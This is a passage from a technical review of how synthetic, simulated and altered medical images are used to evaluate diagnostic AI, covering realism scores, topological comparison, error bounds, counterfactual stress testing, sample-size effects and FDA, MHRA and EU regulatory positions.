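The head CTs had the opposite problem. Kahaki and colleagues simulated 1,000 scans with contrast agent and 1,000 without, all from one detailed digital head, varying the arteries at the base of the brain. The anatomy is possible by design. But the patient scans came from machines by five manufacturers, with X-ray tube voltages from 70 to 150 kilovolts, and the simulated scans clustered tightly in a small part of the patient scans' range. The scores in the table use only average brightness, so a wrong calibration could account for some of the mismatch. The simulated scans without contrast agent scored close to zero, as expected, because every patient in the comparison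 had received it.

ScoreCard sets no pass mark. Kahaki and colleagues argue that a universal threshold may not make sense, because the meaning of a score depends on the features, the type of image and the intended use. That is fair, but it leaves a tester unable to tell whether an overlap of 0.76 is enough. It would help to have evidence that sets with better scores give more accurate estimates of a diagnostic model's performance, but Kahaki and colleagues are still working on that link. ScoreCard can already expose a bad dataset, such as one with no dense breasts, but good scores won't be evidence of diagnostic realism until that link is established.

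### Comparing shapes with topology

A newer approach compares how the parts of an image connect. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) describes a method that Yulia Gel, a statistician at Virginia Tech, and her colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It combines statistics with computational topology, the study of features such as connected pieces and holes. The team used it to compare synthetic mammograms with patient data in work involving different radiation doses, which Sizikova and colleagues also varied in M-SYNTH. Gel says she wants a trial with synthetic data to reach the same conclusions as a trial with patients.

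The usual tool in computational topology is persistent homology. *Parameters, Properties, and Process* (2023) used it to compare real and generated microscope images of metal. For a mammogram, where ligaments appear as bright strands, it could work like this:

1. Start with a brightness threshold of 255 (white) and lower it one grey level at a time, keeping only the pixels at or above the threshold.
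2. Note the level at which each separate bright piece appears.
3. When two pieces join, note the level at which the newer one stops being separate. Do the same for holes, which appear when a ring closes and vanish when it fills in.
4. Plot each piece and hole as a point, with the level at which it appeared on one axis and the level at which it vanished on the other. This plot is the persistence diagram.

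Suppose a ligament has a brightness of about 200 along its whole length. As the brightness threshold is lowered, the ligament appears as one piece at 200. If a generator leaves a gap in it with a brightness of 90, two pieces appear at 200 and join only at 90. The second piece lasts for 110 grey levels, whereas pieces caused by noise usually last for a few. The gap would hardly change the histogram of grey levels, so a GAN like the one Kelkar and colleagues tested can match the histogram and still break ligaments.

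To compare two sets of images, a tester needs a distance between their sets of diagrams. The survey *Persistence-based topological optimization* (2026) describes one that measures the least total effort needed to turn the diagrams of the real images into those of the generated ones. Some researchers add this distance to a GAN's loss so that the generator learns to avoid wrong connections. If a tester then uses the same distance to check the quality of that GAN's images, the result will make them seem more realistic than they are.

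The topological diagram doesn't record where anything is, so a mass in the chest muscle can give the same diagram as a mass in the breast. William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025) describes a test for brain scans that keeps the location. It treats each scan as a continuous function and calculates a margin of error that holds across the whole brain at once, which lets researchers compare real and generated scans region by region.

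Persistence diagrams are also stable, meaning that if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no point in the diagram moves by more than $\varepsilon$. This makes the method robust to noise. It also means that an adversarial image that differs from the original by at most one grey level per pixel has nearly the same diagram, even if it makes a diagnostic model miss the cancer. A close topological match therefore doesn't guarantee that a trial would reach the same conclusion. The direct check is to run the same comparison on synthetic and real patients, as the VICTRE team did in 2018.

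### Whether the evidence of disease survives

Diagnostic realism is harder to assess automatically because it depends on the disease, and many researchers skip the blinded diagnosis by radiologists that would confirm it. *MAM-E* had a radiologist judge its whole generated mammograms, but no radiologist assessed the images it made by inserting masses into healthy mammograms.

An indirect test of realism is to train a network only on generated images and see whether it works on patient images. It should if the generated images contain the same evidence of disease. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez found that such networks usually did worse than networks trained on real images, and that Dice overlap on outlining tasks was a median of 10.2% lower. They also found that adding generated images to real ones improved the median Dice overlap by 1.2% and classification accuracy by 4.3%, but they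 judged only 60 of the 160 studies to have a low risk of bias, so the gains may be smaller than they look.

A training result can't replace checking the test images. A network can learn from a set with some wrong labels because the correct ones outnumber them, but the same wrong labels in a test set would distort the score.

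## Whether failure on a made image predicts failure on patients

Suppose a tester blurs a mammogram and a diagnostic model then misses the cancer in it. To conclude that the model will miss cancers in patients, the tester needs four premises:

1. The image could occur in practice, meaning that some combination of patient, scanner and operator would produce it.
2. The label is right, so the cancer is still visible in the blurred image.
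3. The model failed because of the blur, and not because of something else the software did to the image.
4. Such images are common enough, or the failures harmful enough, to matter.

A model's failure on a made image can be a poor predictor of failure on patients for three separate reasons. The image may contain pixel patterns that no scanner produces, such as those computed by projected gradient descent (PGD). It may be made incorrectly, as when a generator draws no tumour where the label says there is one, or an editing tool leaves a haze that misleads the model by itself. Or it may correctly simulate a real fault that occurs in only one in a million scans.

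The chest-drain test by Pérez-García and colleagues does fairly well on all four. X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung do occur. Some of the labels may be wrong, but the comparison model kept most of its accuracy, so editing artefacts can't explain most of the failure. The situation is also ordinary, because doctors X-ray patients with drains again to check whether the lung has re-expanded.

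### Testing the first three premises

A single real example is better evidence that a made image could occur than any realism score, because the score describes a whole set of images rather than the one that fooled the model. A known physical cause also helps show this. A clinician usually has to check whether the image's label is correct.

Generated images can lower a model's score even when nobody intended to make them harder, which makes the cause of a failure easier to get wrong. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) generated 16,761 chest CT slices with the same mix of age, sex and diagnosis as a real test set, and tested COVID-19 classifiers on both. Precision, the share of flagged slices that really came from COVID-19 patients, was 99.0% on the real slices and 96.4% on the generated ones.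 The AUROC barely changed (0.9996 and 0.9985), so the classifiers still almost always scored COVID-19 slices above the others, but some scores had crossed the threshold for flagging a slice.

A tester who generated images of only elderly patients and saw precision fall by 2.6 points might have blamed the patients' age. Comparing generated images with other generated images is safer because the generator affects both groups, but this works only if it degrades both equally.

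A tester can copy a change in images accurately but still be wrong about its cause. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that the same shift in a model's inputs can come from a change in the population or a fault in the data pipeline, and that a tester has to know which one to reproduce. A hospital's X-rays might become grainier because someone lowered the dose or because the patients are heavier. Adding noise to old X-rays imitates a lower dose reasonably well, but it doesn't reproduce the differences in anatomy and disease that come with heavier patients. In experiments with simulated faults, Leest and colleagues generally estimated a model's performance better when they separated population changes from pipeline faults.

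### How much a rare fault adds

Let $e_0$ be the model's error rate on ordinary scans, $e_1$ its error rate on scans with a fault, and $\pi$ the share of scans that have the fault. The overall error rate is

$$(1-\pi)\,e_0 + \pi\,e_1 = e_0 + \pi\,(e_1 - e_0)$$

If a fault affects 2% of scans and raises their error rate from 5% to 30%, it adds $0.02 \times 25 = 0.5$ percentage points to the overall error rate, bringing it to 5.5%. Errors increase sixfold on scans with the fault, but most patients' scans would be unaffected.

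A rise of half a percentage point in the overall error rate can still matter. Among 100,000 scans a year, 2,000 would have the fault, and the model would get 600 of them wrong instead of 100. If all 2,000 came from one clinic's ageing scanner, that clinic's patients would face an error rate of 30%.

The example also shows why testers make such images. An ordinary test set of 500 patients would contain about ten faulty scans, and the model would get about three of them wrong, which is too few to notice. With simulated faults, a tester can estimate $e_1$ from thousands of scans. The simulation doesn't provide an estimate of $\pi$, which has to come from hospital records or from counting the faults in a random sample of scans.

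Ranking faults by how much they harm a single image can therefore mislead. The tissue classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested fell from 90.7% accuracy to 40.2% under motion blur, but only to 62.8% under the more harmful of two brightness changes. If blur affected 1% of a laboratory's images and that brightness change affected 2%, blur would add about 0.5 percentage points to the error rate and brightness about 0.6. These frequencies are invented, and the laboratory would need real ones to decide which fault to fix first.

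### When an opponent chooses the image

The attack success rate can't replace $e_1$ in this formula, because the tester searches for images that make the model fail instead of drawing them at random. The standard networks that Mouton and colleagues trained got at most 0.04% of images right under attack, yet one of them had a balanced accuracy of 88.6% on unaltered tissue images.

Even real images may not show how often a network fails in general if they were chosen because a network misclassified them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) included ImageNet-A, a test set of unaltered photographs that a network called ResNet-50 had misclassified. People had checked the labels. ResNet-50's error rate on this set is 100% by construction, so it can't be used to estimate the network's error rate on photographs in general.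 Among networks slightly more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so many of the failures were specific to the network used to choose the images.

An attacker who wants a particular patient's cancer to go unreported will search for a change that works and discard the ones that don't, just as the tester does. The number of wrong answers is then roughly the number of scans attacked multiplied by the success rate measured in the test, provided that the tester assumed the right access and perturbation budget. If an intruder altered 50 of 100,000 scans that the model would have read correctly, and succeeded 95% of the time, about 48 patients chosen by the intruder would get a wrong result. The overall error rate would rise by less than 0.05 percentage points, so a hospital that monitored only the average would not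 notice.

A hospital cannot infer the number of attempted attacks or the attacker's access from the test. It has to estimate both from its own security, just as it has to count faulty scans.

### A bound on the difference between generated and real error rates

So far each failure has needed its own argument. A more general approach is to work out how similar the generated images must be to patients' images to guarantee that the error rates on the two sets agree.

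A 0–1 loss counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Let $P$ be the distribution of patients' images together with their correct answers, and $G$ the same for generated images and their labels. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $G$ give to any set of cases $B$:

$$\text{TV}(P,G) = \sup_{B}\,|P(B) - G(B)|$$

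It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Now let $A$ be the set of cases that the model $f$ gets wrong. Its error rate on patients is $P(A)$ and its error rate on generated images is $G(A)$. Since $A$ is one of the sets that the definition covers,

$$|\text{err}_P(f) - \text{err}_G(f)| = |P(A) - G(A)| \leq \text{TV}(P,G)$$

If the distance were 0.03 and the model got 10% of generated images wrong, its error rate on patients would be between 7% and 13%. This would hold for any model. Wrong labels count towards the distance too, because $P$ and $G$ describe images and answers together.

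Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a related bound that separates the two parts. It adds a distance between the images alone to the average disagreement between the labels. They explain that the bound has limited practical use because nobody can estimate this distance accurately from a finite sample if the distributions can have any shape. For example, two sets of 1,000 X-rays from the same hospital have no image in common, so counting matches would suggest a distance of 1, although the true distance is zero.

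The distance is also stricter than a tester needs. Suppose a generator leaves the same faint texture in every image. Images with that texture have probability 1 under $G$ and 0 under $P$, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows any error rate, even though the diagnostic model may ignore the texture.

One way to get a number is to train a detector to tell real images from generated ones. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use the fact that on an equal mix of the two, the best possible detector has an error rate of $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{TV}$. An actual detector with error rate $R$ can't do better than that, so

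$$\text{TV} \geq 1 - 2R$$

Human readers can also serve as detectors. The radiologists in Tordjman's study sorted an equal mix of real and GPT-4o X-rays with 75% accuracy, so the distance between the real and generated images is at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. A model that got 10% of those generated images wrong could have an error rate as high as 60% on patients without violating the bound.

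A weak detector makes the images look better than they are. If it does no better than guessing, the formula shows only that the distance is at least zero, which is true of any two distributions. The tester needs an upper limit on the distance, but a detector gives only a lower limit. Tao and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true distance when both distributions are bell-shaped and the detector has a suitable form. Their image experiment used handwritten digits, though, and there is no guarantee that the estimate would approach the true distance for mammograms.

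Ben-David and colleagues try to make the bound usable by considering only the sets of images on which models of a certain kind could make mistakes. This smaller distance can be estimated from unlabelled samples, with a margin of error that depends on the number of images $m$ and on the models' flexibility, which they measure by a number called the VC dimension, $d$:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

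where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For simple models this works. With $d$ equal to one million, which is modest for a modern image network, and 10,000 images from each source, the margin is about 126. The distance itself can't exceed 2.

In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error is theoretically and practically doable*, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) supplement synthetic data with a few labelled real cases. They divide the range of possible cases into regions, each around one real case, and compare the model's losses on real and synthetic cases in the same region. This gives a lower limit on the true error rate, which could show that a model is bad but not that it is good enough. The method also requires the share of real cases that fall into each region, which they estimate from the generator. If the generator left out a group of patients, the estimate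 would leave them out too, and the test would not reveal the gap. They tested the method on simulated and tabular data, not on images.

### What large comparisons of photograph classifiers found

Since no useful bound is available, researchers have to check directly whether models that do badly on made images also do badly on real ones. Taori and colleagues ran the largest early comparison, using everyday photographs. They evaluated 204 networks under 213 conditions, including corruptions, PGD attacks and several new collections of real photographs.

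They noticed that a better network tends to do better on everything, which makes almost any two tests look related. To remove this effect, they defined effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on the original test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is the accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ is the accuracy that ordinary networks with the same $\text{acc}_1$ typically reach on the new set. If networks that score 80% on the original set usually score 68% on the new one, a network that scores 80% and then 71% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

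By this measure, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. For robustness to PGD attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to some corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, was a better predictor, but training on them didn't make the networks much more robust to new photographs.

Networks trained against pixel attacks did give more consistent answers on one kind of natural change, neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to a person. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one video collection, but they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that standard networks still did better on those frames overall. The gain in consistency might carry over to repeated scans of one patient.

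Later studies are more favourable to corruptions, if the tester picks the right ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that outline objects in street scenes, using 15 simulated corruptions and real photographs taken in bad weather and at night. The average score under corruption had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on the real photographs. The individual corruptions varied widely:

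| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a corruption's name and appearance are poor guides to what it predicts. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores without correcting for ordinary accuracy, so their 0.76 isn't comparable with Taori's 0.24. Some of their correlation probably arises because better networks tend to do better on both tests. If ordinary accuracy explains the agreement, the corruption test adds nothing to an ordinary accuracy test, though a hospital that only wants to know which of several products will do best may not care why the scores agree.

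The medical-image benchmarks described earlier do not show whether failure on a made image predicts failure on patients. Mouton and colleagues, for example, used only simulated faults and say that testing on independently collected images is still needed.

### Counterfactual stress testing

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues provide the most direct medical evidence in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026). They made counterfactual images that imitate another scanner and checked whether a model's performance changed on them in the same way as on real images from that scanner.

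Their generator is a deep structural causal model. The "causal" part is a diagram of what influences what. In the chest X-ray version, the scanner and the patient's recorded sex both affect the image and don't affect each other. In the mammography version only the scanner appears. A neural network called a hierarchical variational autoencoder learns how these attributes affect the pixels, from images labelled with scanner and sex but not with any diagnosis. It makes a counterfactual image as follows:

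1. Take a real image and its recorded attributes, such as "Philips scanner, female".
2. Infer the latent variables, which are the numbers the network needs, in addition to those attributes, to reconstruct this particular image. They should capture the patient's anatomy.
3. Replace "Philips" with the name of the other scanner and keep the latent variables.
4. Decode the result into a new image.

Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 images. They trained on images from one manufacturer's machines and tested on images from the other's, or trained on one sex and tested on the other, or changed both manufacturer and sex at once. They also trained classifiers on mammograms from EMBED, to sort breasts into four density categories rather than detect cancer. These classifiers were trained on images from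 one scanner model (Selenia Dimensions) and tested on images from three others. The team used three network designs and trained each three times from different random starting points.

Comparing real images from different scanners can mislead if the patients also differ, so the team selected X-rays from the new scanner or sex to match the original test set's distribution of pneumonia and age groups. For mammograms, they matched the density categories. Each set of counterfactual images had the same size and mix of labels as the matching real set. For comparison, they applied five classical perturbations to the original test images: changes in gamma, contrast, brightness and sharpness, and blur.

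The study measured how much each classifier's performance changed on the made images and on the matched real ones, then correlated the two changes across classifiers. Kendall's τ in the table is the share of classifier pairs that the two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Change | Results compared | Correlation, counterfactual | Correlation, best classical | τ, counterfactual | τ, best classical |
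|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 |
| Scanner and sex | 36 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Mammography scanner | 27 | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower |

Tests on the counterfactual images also correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in every X-ray scanner comparison, 83% of the sex comparisons and 96% of the mammography comparisons. The direction wasn't always obvious. Classifiers trained on Philips images did better on images from the other manufacturer, IDC, while those trained on IDC images did worse on Philips images.

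### What the correlation of 0.93 can and can't predict

The 18 results behind the 0.93 are not independent, because they come from three network designs that share training data and test patients, and from only two changes of scanner. Stammel and colleagues say this, and give no p-values for that reason.

Judging by the lower value of τ, the test probably predicted which change of scanner would do harm, but not which classifier's performance would fall most. Eighteen classifiers form 153 pairs, and in 81 of these one classifier was moving to Philips images and the other to IDC images. Suppose performance fell for every classifier in the first group and rose for every one in the second, and the counterfactual images predicted each direction correctly. All 81 pairs would then be in the right order. If the images carried no information about the order of the remaining 72 pairs, in which both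 classifiers moved to the same scanner, τ would be about $81/153 = 0.53$, slightly more than the 0.49 that Stammel and colleagues found.

The values of τ for sex, and for scanner and sex together, are better in this respect because they are higher than the differences between the groups alone could produce. Small differences between classifiers may also be partly noise, because the matched scanner sets contained only 121 and 153 images with pneumonia.

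Knowing which change will do harm is still useful. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several network designs across public X-ray collections and found that the loss of performance depended more on the pair of collections than on the network. A hospital about to replace its scanners would want to be warned of such a loss, but it shouldn't use a correlation like this one to choose between two products for the same scanner.

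Predicted changes can also be consistently too small despite a high correlation. For the Senograph 2000D mammography scanner, predictions from the counterfactual images were off by an average of 0.031 in AUROC. The classical perturbations suggested almost no loss and were off by 0.033 to 0.040, so the real loss was probably about that large, and the counterfactual images showed only a small part of it. The counterfactual images did much better for the Clearview scanner, with an average error of 0.003 against at least 0.013 for the classical perturbations. For the Lorad Selenia, they did slightly worse than all five classical perturbations.

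The comparison with classical perturbations is somewhat unfair. Blur of a fixed strength isn't matched to a particular scanner, so it can't predict that performance will fall when the scanner changes in one direction and rise in the other. The classifiers had also seen blurred and recoloured images during training. Adjusting brightness, sharpness and noise to match a few images from the new scanner would have been a stronger baseline, and much easier to build than a causal model.

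The generator's training data included images from all the target scanners, though not from the test patients. The method therefore replaces labelled images from a new scanner with unlabelled ones, which are easier to get, but it can't predict what will happen on a scanner that nobody has used yet. Stammel and colleagues limit their claim to changes that the training data represent.

The labels on the generated images may also be wrong. In the test data, 6.1% of the Philips images and 2.0% of the IDC images showed pneumonia. If the training data had the same imbalance, the generator might have learned to add faint signs of pneumonia along with the look of a Philips scanner, as Cohen and colleagues' CycleGANs did with brain tumours. Matching the test sets doesn't prevent this, and Stammel and colleagues leave a review by radiologists to future work. The intervention on sex is even harder to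 interpret because it may change anatomy, the way staff took the X-ray, or some shortcut that differs between men and women in the data.

### Synthetic test sets checked against real ones

A counterfactual test predicts a change in performance. Some researchers want to use synthetic data to estimate performance itself, especially for groups with few patients. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (2024) points out that the data must meet a higher standard for this than for training, because the estimate is accurate only if the test set represents the intended patients.

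van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, checked the idea on tables of medical and financial records. They trained a generator on a small real test set, had it produce more records for small groups, and compared the resulting estimates with the accuracy on a much larger real set. For groups defined by two features, such as young women, synthetic records reduced the average error of the estimates by about 41% compared with the small test set alone. This seems impossible at first, because the generator has no information beyond that same small set. But it can learn from the whole set how features relate to each other, and apply this to a group with only a few members.

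They also used US cancer records to predict how seven models would perform on UK patients. They gave the generator the distribution of some features in the UK data, and it filled in the rest. The estimates were off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.258 for assuming that the US results would carry over. The synthetic records also ranked the models correctly. The method assumes that the remaining features depend on the known ones in the same way in both countries. This assumption is easier to defend for a table of features such as age and tumour stage than for the pixels of a scan from an unfamiliar machine.

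In a similar test with images, Ibrahim and colleagues generated 71,037 chest CT slices with the same mix of patients as a large real test set and measured how well COVID-19 classifiers did in groups defined by sex and age. Ranking seven groups by performance on the generated slices gave the same order as the large real set, a rank correlation of 1.00. A smaller real set of 16,761 slices gave a correlation of 0.68 when the groups were ranked by sensitivity and 0.61 when they were ranked by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. A correct ranking doesn't guarantee accurate scores, so the table shows the average error in the estimated MCC.

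| Group's slices in the small real set | Using generated slices | Using the small real set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

Generated slices gave better estimates for the small groups and worse ones for the large groups. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using the slices to find groups that need attention, then taking each group's score from whichever source is more reliable for its size.

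However, the generator was trained on 62,829 real slices, which make up 72% of the pool that Ibrahim and colleagues later divided into the large and small real test sets. Its training data therefore included most of the images it was supposed to predict results for. A hospital with only the small set couldn't have trained this generator, and a hospital that also had the other slices could have tested the classifiers on them directly.

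The perfect ranking is also a little puzzling, because a separate age classifier recognised the requested age group in only 37% of the generated slices, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. That classifier may have been poor. Part of the agreement in MCC could also come from the share of COVID-19 patients in each group, which affects MCC and was the same in both sets by design. This wouldn't explain the agreement in sensitivity.

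Using the same generator for training and testing causes a related error. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) trained models on synthetic records and tested them on other records from the same generator, which overestimated their performance on real data. The models had learned the generator's mistakes, which counted as correct answers because the test data contained them too. Testing on data from a different generator reduced the overestimate. Developers increasingly train diagnostic models on generated images, so a tester should find out which generator they used before choosing one for the test.

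## Generated images as evidence in a device submission

A manufacturer that wants to sell a diagnostic AI has to show a regulator that it works, and generated images can cheaply produce many test results. Whether those results count as evidence depends on what the manufacturer wants to prove. An image that exposes a fault can be useful even if few patients have scans like it, but estimating how many cancers the AI will miss requires images that represent the patients it will be used on.

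### The FDA's draft guidance

The most detailed US text is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what manufacturers should include in a submission. It was still marked as a draft on FDA's website in July 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the planned final version on the B-list, which has lower priority than the A-list. Even the final version would contain recommendations, not binding rules.

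The FDA says little about synthetic data directly, except that manufacturers should explain in full how they generated the data and why the data suit their purpose. It sets no maximum share of synthetic data and no threshold for realism. It defines synthetic data as generally containing no real information about individuals. That definition fits a simulated breast in M-SYNTH, but not a patient's CT scan with an added nodule, because nearly every voxel still comes from the patient. A manufacturer that uses edited scans should probably document both the patients and the editing.

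Other parts of the draft matter more for altered images:

| Images or data | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|
| Shifted, rotated, brightened or noisy copies | Consider such changes in precision studies, which measure how much the output varies between repeated measurements |
| Images with foreseeable changes in quality or use | Test robustness where the risk justifies it |
| Images crafted to deceive the model | Treat them as a cybersecurity risk, and consider adversarial training and strict input checks |
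| Artificially generated data | Explain the method and why the data are suitable |

The agency accepts simulated data most explicitly for precision studies, which it says may use phantoms (objects that stand in for patients), simulated data or clinical data. These studies don't need a reference standard, because they check only whether the output stays the same. If rotating an image slightly changes its cancer score from 0.9 to 0.2, the device is unstable whether or not the patient has cancer.

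The draft's cybersecurity section covers images crafted to deceive a model under the name "model evasion". The minimum tests there are penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system, and fuzz testing, in which they feed it malformed input. An image made by projected gradient descent (PGD) is a well-formed file, so a device could pass an ordinary fuzz test and still misread it. The FDA doesn't ask for accuracy under a particular attack or perturbation budget, so a submission could follow the draft's wording and still provide very little information about worst-case accuracy.

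For the main accuracy test, the agency wants data that the developers have never seen, generally from different hospitals than the training data. It suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites. Manufacturers should process the test data only in ways that represent real use. Images blurred far beyond what a hospital would accept therefore belong in a separate robustness report, where they can't distort the main accuracy figure.

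### The 2026 discussion paper and FDA research

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and asked for comments by October 19. The paper covers devices that contain generative AI, which the agency defines as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce synthetic content (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It does not cover conventional tumour detectors tested on generated images, though some of its ideas could apply to them. The FDA states that the paper is not draft or final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence.

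Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA would allow synthetic data to supplement an evaluation on real patient inputs where real data are scarce. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps manufacturers with submissions and has campaigned for less testing before release, so its enthusiasm for parts of the FDA's paper is unsurprising. The proposed tests suit a chatbot much better than a mammography system, since the robustness tests include repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations, and the adversarial tests use manipulative prompts.

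The FDA is also studying synthetic data in its own research programme. One project, "Generative Data Augmentation using Adversarial Examples for Increasing Model Generalizability", uses adversarial images to train models rather than test them, judging by its title. Another simulates CT scans of children with bleeding inside the skull, a group from whom it would be difficult to collect many real scans. These projects don't commit FDA reviewers to accepting the resulting images.

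### The British and European positions

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) convened an expert group on synthetic data with the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation. The group's report is not official MHRA guidance. *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device (AIaMDs)* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with tables of patient records and excludes synthetic images, although some of its principles may inform later guidance on them.

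Reich and colleagues distinguish four levels of reliance:

| Level | Role of the synthetic data |
|---|---|
| 1 | Supplements an already large set of real data |
| 2 | Fills gaps in real data, together with expert knowledge or mechanistic models |
| 3 | Extends limited real data by interpolation or by generating more cases |
| 4 | Provides most of the evidence, without further real-world evidence or expert adjustment |

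They write that regulatory evidence should rarely be purely synthetic, and then only with a very strong justification. Reliance on synthetic data should generally decrease as the device's risk increases. The levels are a little awkward for simulations because they combine the amount of synthetic data with how it was made. A trial entirely on simulated breasts relies on synthetic data as heavily as level 4, but draws on the expert knowledge described in level 2. A manufacturer would do better to describe the simulation than to argue about which level it belongs to.

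The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with manufacturers to try out regulatory approaches on real products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a cautionary result from TORTUS, a product that turns speech in consultations into clinical notes. TORTUS's Context Guardrail was designed to stop users from manipulating the product into acting outside its purpose. The guardrail significantly reduced such behaviour in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the product.

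The guardrail may still stop an attacker, but the virtual test couldn't predict its benefit in ordinary use. Experts advising the MHRA warned that manufacturers who rely on synthetic or adversarial tests may optimise for rare conditions and miss variation that occurs in practice. Similarly, a diagnostic model trained to withstand PGD might improve its score under attack from 0% to 60% but find the same number of cancers at a hospital that nobody attacks.

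The European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly mentions adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and, where appropriate, to include measures against inputs designed to make them fail, but it does not prescribe a particular attack or perturbation budget. The high-risk category includes medical AI that needs assessment by an outside body under the EU's device rules. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest.

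### Keeping generated tests independent

When a manufacturer tests a device on patient images, it can keep the test reasonably independent by using patients and hospitals that were not used in development. An image generator creates several connections between development and test data that are less obvious than shared patients or hospitals.

The generator and the device may have learned from the same images. The FDA gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler, and warns that false associations are hard to detect when they occur in both the development and the test data. A generator trained on those photographs would learn to draw rulers beside melanomas. A classifier that had learned only to detect rulers would then do very well on the generated images.

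Test data can also leak into training through generated images. Suppose a manufacturer trains a generator on images from its sequestered test patients, then uses the generated images to train the device. The device has then learned from the test patients, even though nobody copied a test image into the training set, and its score on them may be too high.

The device may also have been used to generate or select the test images. In the Pittsburgh mammography study, for example, the discriminator began as a copy of the diagnostic model. Discarding generated images for which the device's output is ambiguous makes the test easier, while searching for images it misclassifies makes the test harder.

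A manufacturer that dislikes a test result can also generate a new test set just by changing the random seed, whereas with patient data it would have to find more patients. The FDA wants manufacturers to set their protocols and data selection methods in advance. For generated images, these should include the generator's version, its prompts and settings, the random seeds and the rules for discarding images.

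The generator is best trained on patients from hospitals that contributed no data to the device's development. But a manufacturer with diagnosed patients from those hospitals could test the device on them directly. The generator is worth using only if it adds something, such as rare combinations of findings, or if the images have no diagnoses attached, as with the scanner counterfactuals made by Stammel and colleagues.

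Simulators have an advantage here because they don't learn from training images. A public dataset such as M-SYNTH can still lose its independence once developers train on it.

### What 2,000 images from 50 patients are worth

Suppose a manufacturer takes scans of 50 patients with cancer and generates 40 versions of each, varying the scanner, noise and positioning, to make 2,000 images. If the device flags 95% of them, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about ±1.0 percentage point.

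That formula assumes 2,000 independent cases. Here, a device that finds a large, obvious tumour in one version will probably find it in the other 39, and a device that misses a faint tumour may miss it in all of them. If $n$ is the total number of images, $m$ the number per patient and $\rho$ the within-patient correlation of the device's results, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

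The correlation is 0 if two versions of the same patient are no more alike in their results than versions of different patients, and 1 if the device always gives the same result for every version of a patient. With a correlation of 0.8,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2{,}000}{1+39\times0.8} \approx 62$$

The margin of error is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{62}} \approx 0.054$$

or ±5.4 percentage points. The FDA warns that ignoring correlations within patients can make confidence intervals too narrow, and this could change a decision. The agency describes comparing the lower end of the interval with a performance goal set in advance. If the goal were 90% sensitivity, the device would pass with the naive lower limit of 94.0% and fail with the correct one of 89.6%. With so few effective cases, the simple formula is itself rough. The Wilson interval, which usually works better for small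 samples, runs from about 86% to 98%.

Generating more images hardly helps, because the effective sample size approaches $50/0.8 = 62.5$ as the number of images per patient grows. A million images of these patients would provide barely more information than 2,000 images. The table assumes 95% sensitivity and a correlation of 0.8 throughout.

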